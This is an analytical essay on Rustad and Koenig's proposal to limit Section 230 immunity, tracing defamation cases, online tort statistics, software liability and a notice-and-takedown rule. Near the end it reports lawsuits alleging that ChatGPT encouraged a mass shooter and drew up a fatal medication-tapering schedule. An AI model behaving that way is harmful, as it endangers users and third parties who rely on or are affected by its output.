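# Rustad and Koenig's "Rebooting Cybertort Law" and the extension of tort liability online

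## The article and the law of online liability in 2005

*Rebooting Cybertort Law*, published in the Washington Law Review in May 2005, is an article on American tort law and the internet by Michael Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, and Thomas Koenig, who chaired the sociology department at Northeastern University. A cybertort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, committed through the internet, such as a libel on a message board or a fraudulent sale on an auction site. The two argue that courts had expanded a narrow statutory protection for companies that carry other people's content until it blocked almost every tort claim against them. Since the wrongdoer had often vanished or had no money, the injured person was left with nobody worth suing. Rustad and Koenig propose a limited duty for these companies to remove or block a continuing tort or crime on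 their services once they have actual notice of it, meaning real knowledge of specific unlawful content.

"Rebooting Cybertort Law" calls these companies "ISPs", for internet service providers, but uses the term for websites and search engines as well as firms that sell internet access. "Intermediary" is a better word for so wide a class. Rustad and Koenig do not want to abolish the protection altogether. They accept that intermediaries need some protection from liability for what users post, and that the internet could not have developed as it did without it.

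The duty Rustad and Koenig propose concerns harm from other people's content. In footnote 29 they exclude from the article intermediaries' liability for their own direct torts, such as invading a person's privacy or negligently enabling a virus to spread. They consider the growth of that liability necessary in the long run, but they do not work out its rules. They expect new torts to follow once the immunity shrinks, and they point to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the New York decision that opened the way to modern product liability. In their 2001 book, *In Defense of Tort Law*, they had predicted that new torts would soon protect consumers online. "We were mistaken," they write in 2005, and they blame the immunity, citing their own count of court victories, in which companies did far better than consumers.

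### Torts and defamation

A tort entitles the injured person to sue for money or a court order. Some torts, such as striking someone or lying to get a stranger's savings, require intent. Negligence covers carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and so caused the harm. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, and American courts have applied it to makers of some defective products. Much of the argument about intermediaries concerns duty. The common law, which judges have built up case by case, generally does not oblige anyone to help a stranger. Rustad and Koenig recall the old textbook example of a strong swimmer with a boat and a rope who may lawfully watch another person drown. They also recall exceptions, such as a ship captain's duty to save a seaman who has fallen overboard.

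Defamation was the tort at the centre of the early internet cases. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, lists its four elements, which the course reader *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* quotes. A claim requires a false and defamatory statement about another person, an unprivileged "publication" of it to a third party, and fault amounting at least to negligence. The statement must also have caused special harm or be of a kind that supports a claim without it. "Publication" means any communication to a third person, printed or not.

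The law assigns liability for spreading a libel according to how much control each party has over it. A newspaper chooses and edits what it prints, so it is liable for a defamatory statement in its pages even if nobody has drawn its attention to the statement. As Jonathan Zittrain (2018) explains in his *Zeran v. AOL* essay, if the New York Times prints a letter to the editor that defames someone, that person can sue the newspaper as well as the letter's author. A distributor, such as a bookseller, library or newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory matter. Lawyers call having reason to know "constructive notice", because the law treats the distributor as knowing what it should have known. A common carrier, such as a telephone company, is not liable because it only transmits messages and has no control over them.

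Rustad and Koenig quote a description of publishers as strictly liable, whereas *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, a later essay in the bulletin of the Yale Journal on Regulation, takes the Restatement to require negligence. Under either standard, a distributor may escape liability by proving that it did not know of the statement, but a publisher cannot. The Restatement also treats telegraph operators like booksellers, so an operator who knows a message is libellous may be liable for sending it.

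### Cubby, Stratton Oakmont and Section 230

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal trial court in New York became the first that had to decide which of these an online service resembled. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. An independent company managed its Journalism Forum, which carried *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. In 1990 Robert Blanchard and his company Cubby developed a rival called *Skuttlebut*. They alleged that *Rumorville* had called *Skuttlebut* a "new start-up scam", suggested that its staff obtained *Rumorville*'s stories through a back door, and claimed that an earlier employer had "bounced" Blanchard.

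Rustad and Koenig mistakenly attribute these statements to a CompuServe subscriber. A separate firm, Don Fitzpatrick Associates, published the newsletter and loaded it straight into CompuServe's computers under a contract with the forum's manager. CompuServe had no contract with that firm and no chance to read an issue before it went out. Because of these facts, the judge held that CompuServe was a distributor, comparing it to a library with a vast stock. He relied partly on *Smith v. California* (1959). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let a state punish a bookseller for an obscene book whose contents he did not know, because booksellers would then stock only what they had inspected. The plaintiffs had no specific facts showing that CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements, so CompuServe won without a trial.

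Four years later, a New York state judge, Stuart Ain, reached a different result about a different kind of service in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and ran a financial bulletin board called "Money Talk". In October 1994 an unidentified user posted that a share offering by the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont was "100% criminal fraud" and that the firm was a cult of brokers who lied for a living. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and compared its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. It used software to screen postings for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" enforced written guidelines and could delete messages. Prodigy argued that nobody could review by hand all of the 60,000 messages that arrived each day.

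Ain agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores or libraries, but he ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control. The ruling left Prodigy's liability undecided. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that June that the case could now go to trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had used sufficient care. The parties settled that October without a trial. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Prodigy said it was sorry if the postings had injured the plaintiffs' reputation, but its lawyers insisted that this was not an apology.

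The two rulings gave intermediaries a reason not to moderate. A service that deleted some offensive messages risked being held liable as a publisher for all the messages it left up, while a service that deleted nothing could expect the more lenient distributor standard. Ain anticipated this objection and thought that customers who wanted a family-oriented service would pay enough to cover the added legal risk, but he cited no figures, and the industry did not share his confidence. Neither case settled whether an intermediary should be liable if it ignored a specific complaint. CompuServe had received no complaints about the statements at issue, and once Ain had classified Prodigy as a publisher, its liability did not depend on notice.

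Congress responded to *Stratton Oakmont* within a year. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted a bill to encourage voluntary moderation, as an alternative to a proposal by Senator James Exon that would have made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. According to *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills combined both proposals in the Communications Decency Act, for reasons that remain unclear. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions in 1997, but the Cox–Wyden text survived as Section 230.

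Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. It also protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Whoever creates or develops the content, even in part, remains liable for it. The statute, whose full text appears in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*, does not affect federal criminal law and bars only state-law claims that are inconsistent with it.

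The purposes Congress wrote into Section 230 are in tension. Congress wanted to remove "disincentives" to filtering tools that parents could use, but also to keep the internet market free of federal and state regulation. The committee gave Section 230 half a page in its report, where it emphasized protection for services that restrict objectionable material and listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one specific aim. The statute's key sentence goes further than that aim required. It forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of other people's content on any ground, when Congress could have said only that moderating content does not make a service a publisher. The sentence does not mention distributors.

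### Zeran and the reach of the immunity

That silence became the central issue in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997). On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to ask for "Ken" at the Seattle home phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posting. Zeran received many angry calls, including death threats, but could not change the number because he ran his business on it. He called AOL the same day. An employee assured him that the company would remove the posting but said its policy was not to publish retractions.

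The next day another advertisement appeared, with new slogans and a request to "please call back if busy". More followed over the next four days, for bumper stickers and key chains. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, and its representatives told him they would soon close the account behind the messages. He also went to the FBI. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. On May 1 an announcer at the Oklahoma City radio station KRXO read the first advertisement on air and urged listeners to call the number. Many more threats followed, and the local police began to watch Zeran's house. The calls fell to fifteen a day only in mid-May, after a newspaper exposed the hoax and the station apologised on air.

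Zeran sued the station and, in April 1996, AOL. He did not sue whoever posted the messages, and he maintained that he could not identify that person because AOL kept poor records. He claimed that AOL had taken too long to remove the messages, refused to retract them and failed to screen out the later ones. The parties disputed when the first posting came down, and no court settled the question. Rustad and Koenig describe the outcome as summary judgment, a ruling on evidence, but AOL won on the pleadings. The judges assumed that everything Zeran alleged was true and held that he would still lose.

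Zeran's main argument was that Section 230 protects intermediaries only from publisher liability. He said that distributors with notice had always been liable, that he had given AOL notice, and that Congress had not changed that rule. Chief Judge Wilkinson, writing for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, rejected this argument based on the technical meaning of publication. Every defamation claim requires publication, and anyone who helps spread a statement, or fails to remove it after someone else posts it, counts as having published it. A bookseller is therefore also a publisher, though the law treats booksellers more leniently. Wilkinson concluded that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", so the statute bars it too. He added that a complaint puts a service in a publisher's position, since it must then decide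 whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message. He also feared that liability on notice would lead services to take down lawful speech.

The statute's wording can bear this reading, but it does not compel it. Wilkinson could cite a leading treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, for the proposition that everyone in the chain publishes. Against him, Congress was responding to a judge who had used "publisher" as the opposite of "distributor", and the whole quarrel in *Stratton Oakmont* had been over which of the two Prodigy was. Rustad and Koenig accordingly accuse the courts of ignoring a distinction that tort law had taken centuries to develop. Cox and Wyden have since said that Wilkinson understood their statute correctly, though the views of two sponsors, offered years later, are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole intended. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case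 in 1998, according to the Internet Law Treatise's entry on *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.*

Another part of the opinion carried the immunity beyond defamation. Zeran had labelled his claims as negligence, and Wilkinson looked past the label, holding that Section 230 bars any cause of action that would make a service liable for information from a third party. By 2005, on Rustad and Koenig's survey of the cases, courts had applied the immunity to claims for:

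- defamation, including claims that rested on distributor liability
- invasion of privacy
- negligence and negligent misrepresentation
- intentional infliction of emotional distress
- interference with business, in a bulk e-mailer's suit against a service that passed on complaints about spam

The defendants varied as much as the claims. Courts protected eBay, Amazon (over its customer reviews) and even a copy shop that rented out computers. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), AOL was immune although it paid the gossip writer Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his column and had the right to demand changes to it. The trial judge said he would have sided with the plaintiffs if the law had left the question open.

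A few judges disagreed with *Zeran*. When the Florida Supreme Court followed it in *Doe v. AOL*, a parent's suit over a paedophile's use of AOL's chat rooms, three justices would have allowed liability for a provider that had notice of the unlawful material. In 2004 a California appeals court became the first since *Zeran* to hold that an internet user who knowingly republishes another person's libel can be liable as a distributor. The state's supreme court had already agreed to review that case, *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, when Rustad and Koenig wrote.

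Section 230 expressly leaves intellectual property law unchanged, so its immunity did not stop copyright and trademark owners from suing intermediaries. In 2001 a federal court in Michigan refused to let the website GreatDomains.com use Section 230 as a defence when the Ford Motor Company sued it over trademark infringement by the site's customers.

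## The diagnosis: online tort law served companies and not consumers

Rustad and Koenig counted court victories to show that consumers had lost out online. They found 562 American internet cases in which a plaintiff won money or a court order between January 1, 1992 and July 1, 2004, and sorted them by main claim and by the kind of party that won and lost. This updated two earlier counts. In *Cybertorts and Legal Lag* (2003), they had found 114 cases with at least one tort claim up to 2002. In *Punitive Damages in Cyberspace* (2004), Rustad searched 484 victories for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant. He found 49 such awards in the decade, none of them to a consumer.

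Intellectual property cases accounted for 58% of the 562 victories, and domain name disputes alone accounted for 25%. Contract cases made up another 13%. Constitutional and statutory cases made up 12%, and most of these were suits by students against public schools that had punished them for something posted on a private website. Only 99 cases, or 18%, were mainly about torts.

Rustad and Koenig then break down a set of 143 tort cases, without explaining where the other 44 came from. They probably counted a case among the 99 only if its main claim was a tort, and included in the 143 any case with at least one tort claim, as they had for the 114 cases in 2003. A trademark suit that also claimed unfair competition would then be among the 143 but not the 99. However, in a footnote they describe the 143 as broken down by "predominant" cause of action, which is evidence against this explanation.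 If they did use the looser test, some of the business victories among the 143 are mainly intellectual property cases.

### What the winning plaintiffs sued for

| Type of claim | Share of the 143 cases | Number, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Business torts and fraud | 35% | 50 |
| Defamation | 25% | 36 |
| Trespass to chattels and conversion | 24% | – |
| Invasion of privacy | 6% | 9 |
| Other intentional torts | 5% | – |
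| Negligence or malpractice | 3% | 4 |
| Product liability or warranty | 1% | 1 |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | 1% | 1 |

Business torts include unfair competition, theft of trade secrets and interference with another firm's contracts. Companies brought 36 of the 50 cases in this group. In 2003, for example, the contact lens seller 1-800 Contacts won an injunction against WhenU.com in a suit that combined unfair competition, copyright and trademark claims.

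Individuals did better in defamation, where 28 of the 36 victories were by one individual over another. In one such case described by Rustad, a doctor won $350,000 in punitive damages over an internet posting that accused him of taking kickbacks.

Trespass to chattels is an old English tort against interfering with someone's movable property. Internet companies revived it against spam, arguing that junk e-mail burdened their computers. In *America Online v. National Health Care Discount* (2001), a federal court in Iowa ordered a bulk e-mailer to pay $2.50 for every thousand unwanted messages, for a total of $337,500, which implies 135 million messages. Conversion, the related tort of treating another person's property as one's own, led to a $65 million judgment over the stolen domain name Sex.com. The defendant fled abroad, and Rustad and Koenig doubted that the plaintiff would ever collect.

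All nine privacy victories went to individuals who had sued neighbours, employers or strangers. Such judgments could also be hard to enforce. In *Griffis v. Luban* (2002), a Minnesota court refused to enforce an Alabama judgment for defamation and invasion of privacy over a Minnesota resident's online statements.

Negligence, which dominates ordinary tort litigation, produced four victories, and companies brought three of those cases. The only product liability case was *Kirby v. B.I. Inc.* (2003). B.I. made equipment for monitoring offenders under house arrest and claimed on its website that the unit in the offender's home would detect any tampering. A murderer cut off his ankle bracelet while out of the unit's range, so the unit did not detect it. When the victim's estate sued, a federal court in Texas found no defect in the product, no breach of warranty and no duty to make a tamper-proof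 device. According to Rustad and Koenig, the estate succeeded only on its claim that the company's statements were false. They list *Kirby* as a product liability victory, but it was really a misrepresentation case, and its only connection to the internet was the company's online advertising.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Rustad and Koenig interpret this record using a 1974 essay by the law professor Marc Galanter, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Galanter distinguished "repeat players", who go to court often, from "one-shotters", who may do so once in their lives. A repeat player has specialist lawyers and experience from earlier cases. It can settle the cases it might lose and fight those likely to set a useful precedent. A one-shotter cheated in an online sale has to find the seller, serve legal papers (perhaps abroad), persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction and then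 locate assets worth seizing.

The online repeat players were companies such as AOL, which brought scores of suits against spammers, and Ford, Mattel and Playboy, which sued repeatedly over their trademarks. Rustad and Koenig add that such companies had shaped the statutes. Congress had given film and music companies new legal tools against copying in 1998, and in 1999 it gave trademark owners a remedy against people who register company names as web addresses.

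Few of the losing defendants were large companies. Small companies, spammers and websites made up 48% of the losing defendants in the 143 cases, individuals about a quarter, and national and international corporations only 11%. (The article gives the number of these corporations as six, but the other figures imply sixteen.) By contrast, a Justice Department study of ordinary tort cases in large counties found that individuals suing businesses brought 37% of the cases, and that 92% of all the cases concerned personal injury.

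The comparison shows that the online docket was unusual, but Rustad and Koenig overstate the share of repeat players among the winners. Their figure of 58% includes 18 small companies and websites, many of which may never have sued before. National and medium-sized companies together won 60 of the 143 cases, and individuals won about as many. Besides, Galanter's theory concerns a party's chances of winning, which nobody can work out from a list of winners.

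Rustad and Koenig found that only one consumer had won anything from a company over an internet transaction in more than a decade. That case was a suit against eleven managers of Mortgage.com, which settled for $4.7 million in 2003. Even this example is doubtful, because the suit alleged breach of fiduciary duty as well as fraud, and managers owe that duty to a company and its investors, not to its customers.

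### Was immunity the cause?

Because the figures cover only victories, they cannot show whether Rustad and Koenig were right to blame Section 230 for the failure of their 2001 prediction. Testing that explanation would require a record of the cases consumers lost, with the judges' reasons, and some estimate of the claims that no lawyer would take.

Immunity defeated some serious claims against intermediaries, including Kenneth Zeran's against AOL. Rustad and Koenig also rely on *Doe v. GTE Corp.* (2003). Pornographers had secretly filmed college athletes in showers and sold the tapes online. The athletes won a judgment of more than $500 million against the sellers, who never appeared in court, then sued the companies that had hosted the websites and lost in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. Rustad and Koenig attribute this loss to Section 230, but Judge Frank Easterbrook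 did not decide how far the statute reached. He ruled against the athletes because state law gave web hosts no duty to protect them, and repealing the immunity would not by itself have created one.

Consumers also won nothing when companies themselves were careless. In June 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly accidentally disclosed the e-mail addresses of 669 patients who had signed up on its website for messages such as medication reminders. Eight states settled with the company, but Rustad notes that no patient obtained damages. Section 230 cannot explain that result, because it gives immunity for other people's content and Eli Lilly released the addresses itself.

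Several other obstacles were at work, and Rustad and Koenig mention most of them:

- **Untraceable defendants.** Many fraudsters used false names and operated from abroad. Most victims never filed a claim at all.
- **Small losses.** Victims of online fraud lost an average of $843 per transaction in the first half of 2004, according to the National Fraud Information Center. Few lawyers would take a case for a share of that.
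- **Arbitration clauses.** In *Lieschke v. RealNetworks* (2000), a federal court held customers to a clause that sent their dispute to private arbitration. A customer who won there would not appear in a count of court victories.
- **No physical injury.** People rarely suffer bodily harm from using a website. Rustad and Koenig themselves call this perhaps the most significant reason for the shortage of personal injury cases.

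Rustad and Koenig have a good reply on the first point. If the fraudster has vanished, the victim has more need to sue the service that carried the fraud, and immunity prevents that suit. But the other obstacles would remain. A buyer who lost $843 would still struggle to pay for a suit against Yahoo, and Yahoo could put an arbitration clause in its terms of use. Cutting back the immunity would have helped mainly people with large losses, such as Zeran.

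### The missing torts and negligent enablement

Rustad and Koenig also report that no plaintiff had won a case over defective software or a faulty internet security product. No computer professional had been held liable for malpractice (work below the standard of a competent professional), and no patient had recovered damages for bad medical treatment given online. These gaps had little to do with Section 230, since each defendant would have been answering for its own product or advice.

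Rustad and Koenig addressed the software gap in a companion article of 2005 by proposing a tort of "negligent enablement". According to a 2012 blog post named after the article, *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime*, software vendors would be liable for defective products and services that let criminals exploit known vulnerabilities. Rustad and Koenig argued that the industry had shifted the cost of making code safe onto its users. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, quotes their complaint that software companies blame break-ins on skilled criminals and careless customers.

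In another article Rustad and Koenig extended the idea to companies that hold sensitive personal data. They relied on a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a company could fix a flaw for $10,000, and leaving it alone carries a 1% chance of a breach that would cost customers $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000, so the company is negligent if it does nothing. A court can use this comparison to decide how much care to require, but not to decide whether the company owes its customers a duty at all, and most of these claims have failed because courts found no duty.

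### Software and data breaches since 2005

Twenty years later, software developers still face almost no tort liability for financial harm. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, attributes this mainly to the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a person from suing in negligence over a financial loss that involves no bodily injury or property damage. When the parties are strangers, judges defend the rule because one careless act could otherwise create unlimited liability. When they are buyer and seller, judges say the contract should decide who bears the loss. Software companies use their contracts to disclaim liability, and courts routinely enforce the disclaimers even when the customer had no chance to negotiate.

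Plaintiffs have fared better when the injury was bodily, which supports the explanation that Rustad and Koenig mention but do not pursue. Musser cites rulings that let plaintiffs proceed when software faults caused a heart monitor to burn a patient's heart and a truck to stall in an open intersection. An Alabama court decided the truck case in 1992, before Section 230 existed.

Data-breach victims have made some progress against the economic loss rule because it varies from state to state. In 2014, in a class action over a breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota examined the rule in eleven states and found that it did not bar the claims at the outset in six of them. The ruling only allowed those claims to continue, and courts elsewhere have used the rule to dismiss similar suits. Federal regulators have punished companies for poor security, but Musser points out that such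 actions do not compensate the people harmed, which was also true for the patients in the Eli Lilly case in 2001.

Official interest in a new tort has grown. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed liability for damage from known vulnerabilities that a company had left unpatched, and in 2023 the Biden administration called for legislation on software liability. Musser objects to proposals that impose liability only when a criminal exploits a vulnerability. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers put the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by the Ukrainian company Linkos Group, which could hardly have stopped them. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that it seems not to have tested properly. Each incident caused losses of about $10 billion, but a rule limited to exploited vulnerabilities could make Linkos liable and would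 not cover CrowdStrike.

The objection applies in part to negligent enablement. Rustad and Koenig limited their tort to known vulnerabilities, so Linkos might well have escaped liability, but the tort would not have covered CrowdStrike, since no criminal was involved. Musser would instead treat software development as a profession and make developers liable for malpractice to customers with whom they have a contract or something close to one. This would create the computer malpractice tort that Rustad and Koenig found missing, but it would not help people who have no such relationship with the developer.

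### Suits over product design

Plaintiffs have gone further with claims that a social media company designed its product badly. They argue that features such as endless scrolling kept young users hooked and damaged their mental health, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. These claims target the company's own decisions instead of what other users posted.

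In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms when she was young. In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In October, when another trial was close, Meta settled with two more plaintiffs, but Snap, the owner of Snapchat, remained a defendant, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*.

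In 2005, Rustad and Koenig could not find a single plaintiff like those in the Los Angeles case, and no internet case had produced damages for mental suffering. The verdict shows that a jury will hold large online companies liable for harm to a user's health, although appeals could still overturn it. It also counts against part of their forecast. They expected new consumer torts to follow once Section 230 immunity shrank, but these plaintiffs reached a verdict while it was still in force by framing their claims to avoid it.

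Makers of chatbots have less protection, because a chatbot composes its own answers. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims, and that Florida had sued OpenAI. In one case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence relies on the old common-law rule about strangers, which a company can invoke with or without Section 230.

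Some newer suits resemble the kinds of tort claims that were missing in 2005. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The same month Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in these suits are true.

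A valid claim does not guarantee payment either. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and a long struggle to earn revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

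## The remedy: liability for intermediaries that ignore actual notice

Rustad and Koenig want to hold the intermediary liable because it is often the only party that the victim of an online wrong can both find and collect money from. A swindler who advertises online may have vanished, but the company that carries the advertisement has an office, assets and usually a log of the account's activity. It can also take the advertisement down.

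Rustad and Koenig support this with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 argument that the law should place a loss on the "least cost avoider", the party able to prevent it most cheaply. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of harm and prevention. They argue that a cheated buyer knows about one bad sale, while Yahoo receives complaints from across its service, so it can see that one seller is behind many of them and close the account. They also expect that a company facing liability would invest in better ways of verifying its customers' identities.

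The argument for liability is strongest once someone has complained, because the intermediary then knows where to look, and victims usually cannot remove the posting themselves, however much they spend. Without a complaint, an intermediary would have to search millions of postings for the few unlawful ones, which Rustad and Koenig accept would be too burdensome. The argument is also stronger for libel and secret filming, which victims cannot avoid, than for the many frauds that a buyer can avoid by refusing to wire money to a stranger. Rustad and Koenig give no figures for the cost of handling complaints, though they concede that companies would pass it on to their customers.

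### Doe v. GTE

The suit by the secretly filmed college athletes seems to fit this argument well. The athletes had little prospect of collecting their award from the sellers of the tapes. Three companies had provided the sellers with internet access and web hosting. One had gone bankrupt, but GTE and its affiliate Genuity were solvent. GTE's contracts banned illegal uses and allowed it to cut off offenders, but the athletes alleged that it never enforced these terms.

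In *Doe v. GTE Corporation*, the trial court ruled for the hosts under Section 230, as a summary by the Internet Library confirms. Contrary to Rustad and Koenig's account, the appeals court did not rule on that ground. Easterbrook (2003) doubted that Congress had meant to protect hosts so broadly. He reasoned that hosts will take no precautions if precautions cost money and they escape liability either way. He found that an odd result for a provision entitled "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material".

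He suggested two narrower readings. Under the first, the sentence about publishers and speakers only defines who qualifies for Section 230's separate protection for services that remove material. Under the second, it bars only claims, such as defamation, that depend on treating the service as a publisher. He did not choose between them, because the choice matters only if state law requires intermediaries to protect people harmed by what their customers post. Stanford Law School's internet centre (Stanford CIS, 2003) therefore described his discussion of Section 230 as dicta, meaning remarks that do not decide the case. In a 2008 case about Craigslist, the Seventh Circuit said only that it had "questioned" whether the provision creates any immunity.

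The athletes could not point to such a rule of state law. They relied on negligent entrustment, the tort that can make a car's owner liable for handing it to an incompetent driver. Easterbrook answered that GTE had sold a service and had not entrusted its equipment to anyone. The sellers' landlord, phone company and delivery service could also have discovered the business with some effort, and state law did not require them to investigate or intervene. A claim for aiding and abetting under federal wiretap law failed too, partly because GTE did not want the scheme to succeed. Easterbrook left open whether GTE's contracts with the sellers created a duty to the athletes, who had not raised the point on appeal. Rustad and Koenig also complain that the athletes were denied discovery, the process for obtaining an opponent's documents, but the athletes did not ask for it on appeal.

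The reason for the ruling matters because immunity is a defence, and removing it helps only a plaintiff who otherwise has a claim. Libel victims would have one, since the common law makes a distributor liable for a libel it knows about. The athletes would still have lost, because to help them Congress would have to create a duty as well as withdraw the immunity. Easterbrook noted that Congress could require hosts to withhold services from criminals.

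Rustad and Koenig do not clearly separate removing an intermediary's immunity from imposing a duty of care on it. Their abstract proposes "a limited duty of care", but elsewhere they write only that an intermediary with notice loses its immunity. They also predict that courts "will begin to impose a duty of care" once the immunity shrinks, which implies that much of the duty did not yet exist.

### How the rule would work

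The proposal adapts the procedure that American copyright law already used:

1. The intermediary appoints an agent to receive complaints, registers the agent with a government office and explains the procedure on its website. Rustad and Koenig suggest the US Copyright Office, which already keeps such a register.
2. The complainant identifies the specific material and gives contact details that the intermediary can verify. The complainant also swears, under penalty of perjury, to facts that would establish a tort, crime or infringement if nobody rebutted them.
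3. The intermediary removes or blocks the material "expeditiously". Rustad and Koenig set no deadline in hours or days.
4. The intermediary tells the person who posted the material, though it may do so after the removal.
5. The poster has fourteen days to challenge the removal or ask for the material to go back up.
6. If the dispute continues, the poster can have a hearing in a federal court.
7. An intermediary that fails to act on notice can owe the victim damages. A complainant who acts in bad faith must compensate both the poster and the intermediary, and in serious cases may also owe punitive damages.

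Rustad and Koenig would not require the intermediary to monitor its service, but they are inconsistent about whether it can acquire notice without a complaint. In the main text they require it to act as soon as it learns of unlawful material from any source, but in a footnote only after hearing from a registered complainant. The difference matters in a case like *Doe v. GTE*, where some of GTE's technicians may have realised what the sellers were offering but, if so, told nobody with authority to cut off the service. GTE would be protected under the footnote but perhaps not under the main text.

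A second condition could defeat the rule's purpose. An intermediary would lose its protection if it benefited financially from the unlawful activity, which Rustad and Koenig define to include direct profit from storing the content. Read literally, this would expose any web host that charges for space to liability, even if nobody had complained. They can hardly have intended this, since they also promise to preserve immunity for hosting.

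### The Porsche advertisement

In August 2004 one of the two authors answered an advertisement on Yahoo for a 2001 Porsche Boxster at less than half its market value. The seller gave no address or telephone number but agreed to meet. Shortly before the meeting, he wrote that he had left for France because his wife needed a heart operation, and he asked for a 10% deposit. Replies about other Porsches on the site were similar. One offered to ship a car from Greece for $10,000, and another asked for $3,000 through Western Union.

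Yahoo had no duty to remove these advertisements or warn other buyers, even after a complaint. Under the proposed rule, the professor could send Yahoo's agent the e-mails with a sworn account of the exchange. Yahoo would have to promptly take down the advertisement and notify the seller, who would probably not defend it before a federal judge. If Yahoo did nothing and another buyer then sent $3,000, that buyer could sue Yahoo for the loss.

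A buyer who paid before anyone complained would still recover nothing from Yahoo, because Yahoo had no notice at the time. The rule would therefore do more to stop a continuing fraud than to compensate its first victims. It also would not require Yahoo to help a victim identify the seller, although Rustad and Koenig criticise the existing law for that omission.

The seller could also return under another name. Rustad and Koenig would take the copyright rule that services must close the accounts of repeat infringers and extend it to fraudsters, but Yahoo would first have to recognise that a new account belonged to the same person. They also think AOL should have been liable to Kenneth Zeran for failing to block new copies of the hoax postings. Blocking copies requires some checking of what users post, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that imposes no duty to monitor.

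### The two models

Rustad and Koenig took most of the procedure from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 512 gives services that meet certain conditions a "safe harbor" from liability for their users' copyright infringement. The remedy's wider scope comes from the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which covers all kinds of illegal content.

| | Rustad and Koenig's rule | DMCA, section 512 | E-Commerce Directive |
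|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Torts, crimes and all infringement of intellectual property | Copyright infringement | All illegal content |
| What obliges a host to act | Actual notice | A formal notice, actual knowledge, or awareness of facts that make infringement apparent | Actual knowledge, or awareness of facts that make illegality apparent |
| Duty to monitor | None | None | None |
| Protection for the poster | Notice of removal, fourteen-day challenge, federal hearing | A procedure for restoring material | Left to member states |
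| Penalty for abusive complaints | Compensation and punitive damages | Compensation, costs and lawyers' fees for knowing misrepresentation | None specified |

The DMCA's knowledge standard is formally broader than Rustad and Koenig's, but the difference has narrowed in practice. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that courts have required a service to be aware of specific infringing material. General awareness that users infringe is not enough, because a service could act on it only by searching for infringements, which the statute does not require.

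Rustad and Koenig illustrate the DMCA's procedure with *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004). The film studios' association complained about a website that invited visitors to "download full length movies online now", and the site's host announced that it would shut the site down. The owner moved to another host and sued the association, but lost because the association had complained in good faith. The case shows that the procedure can resolve a dispute, that a site can easily move, and that a poster can expect to recover little from a complainant who sincerely believes the complaint.

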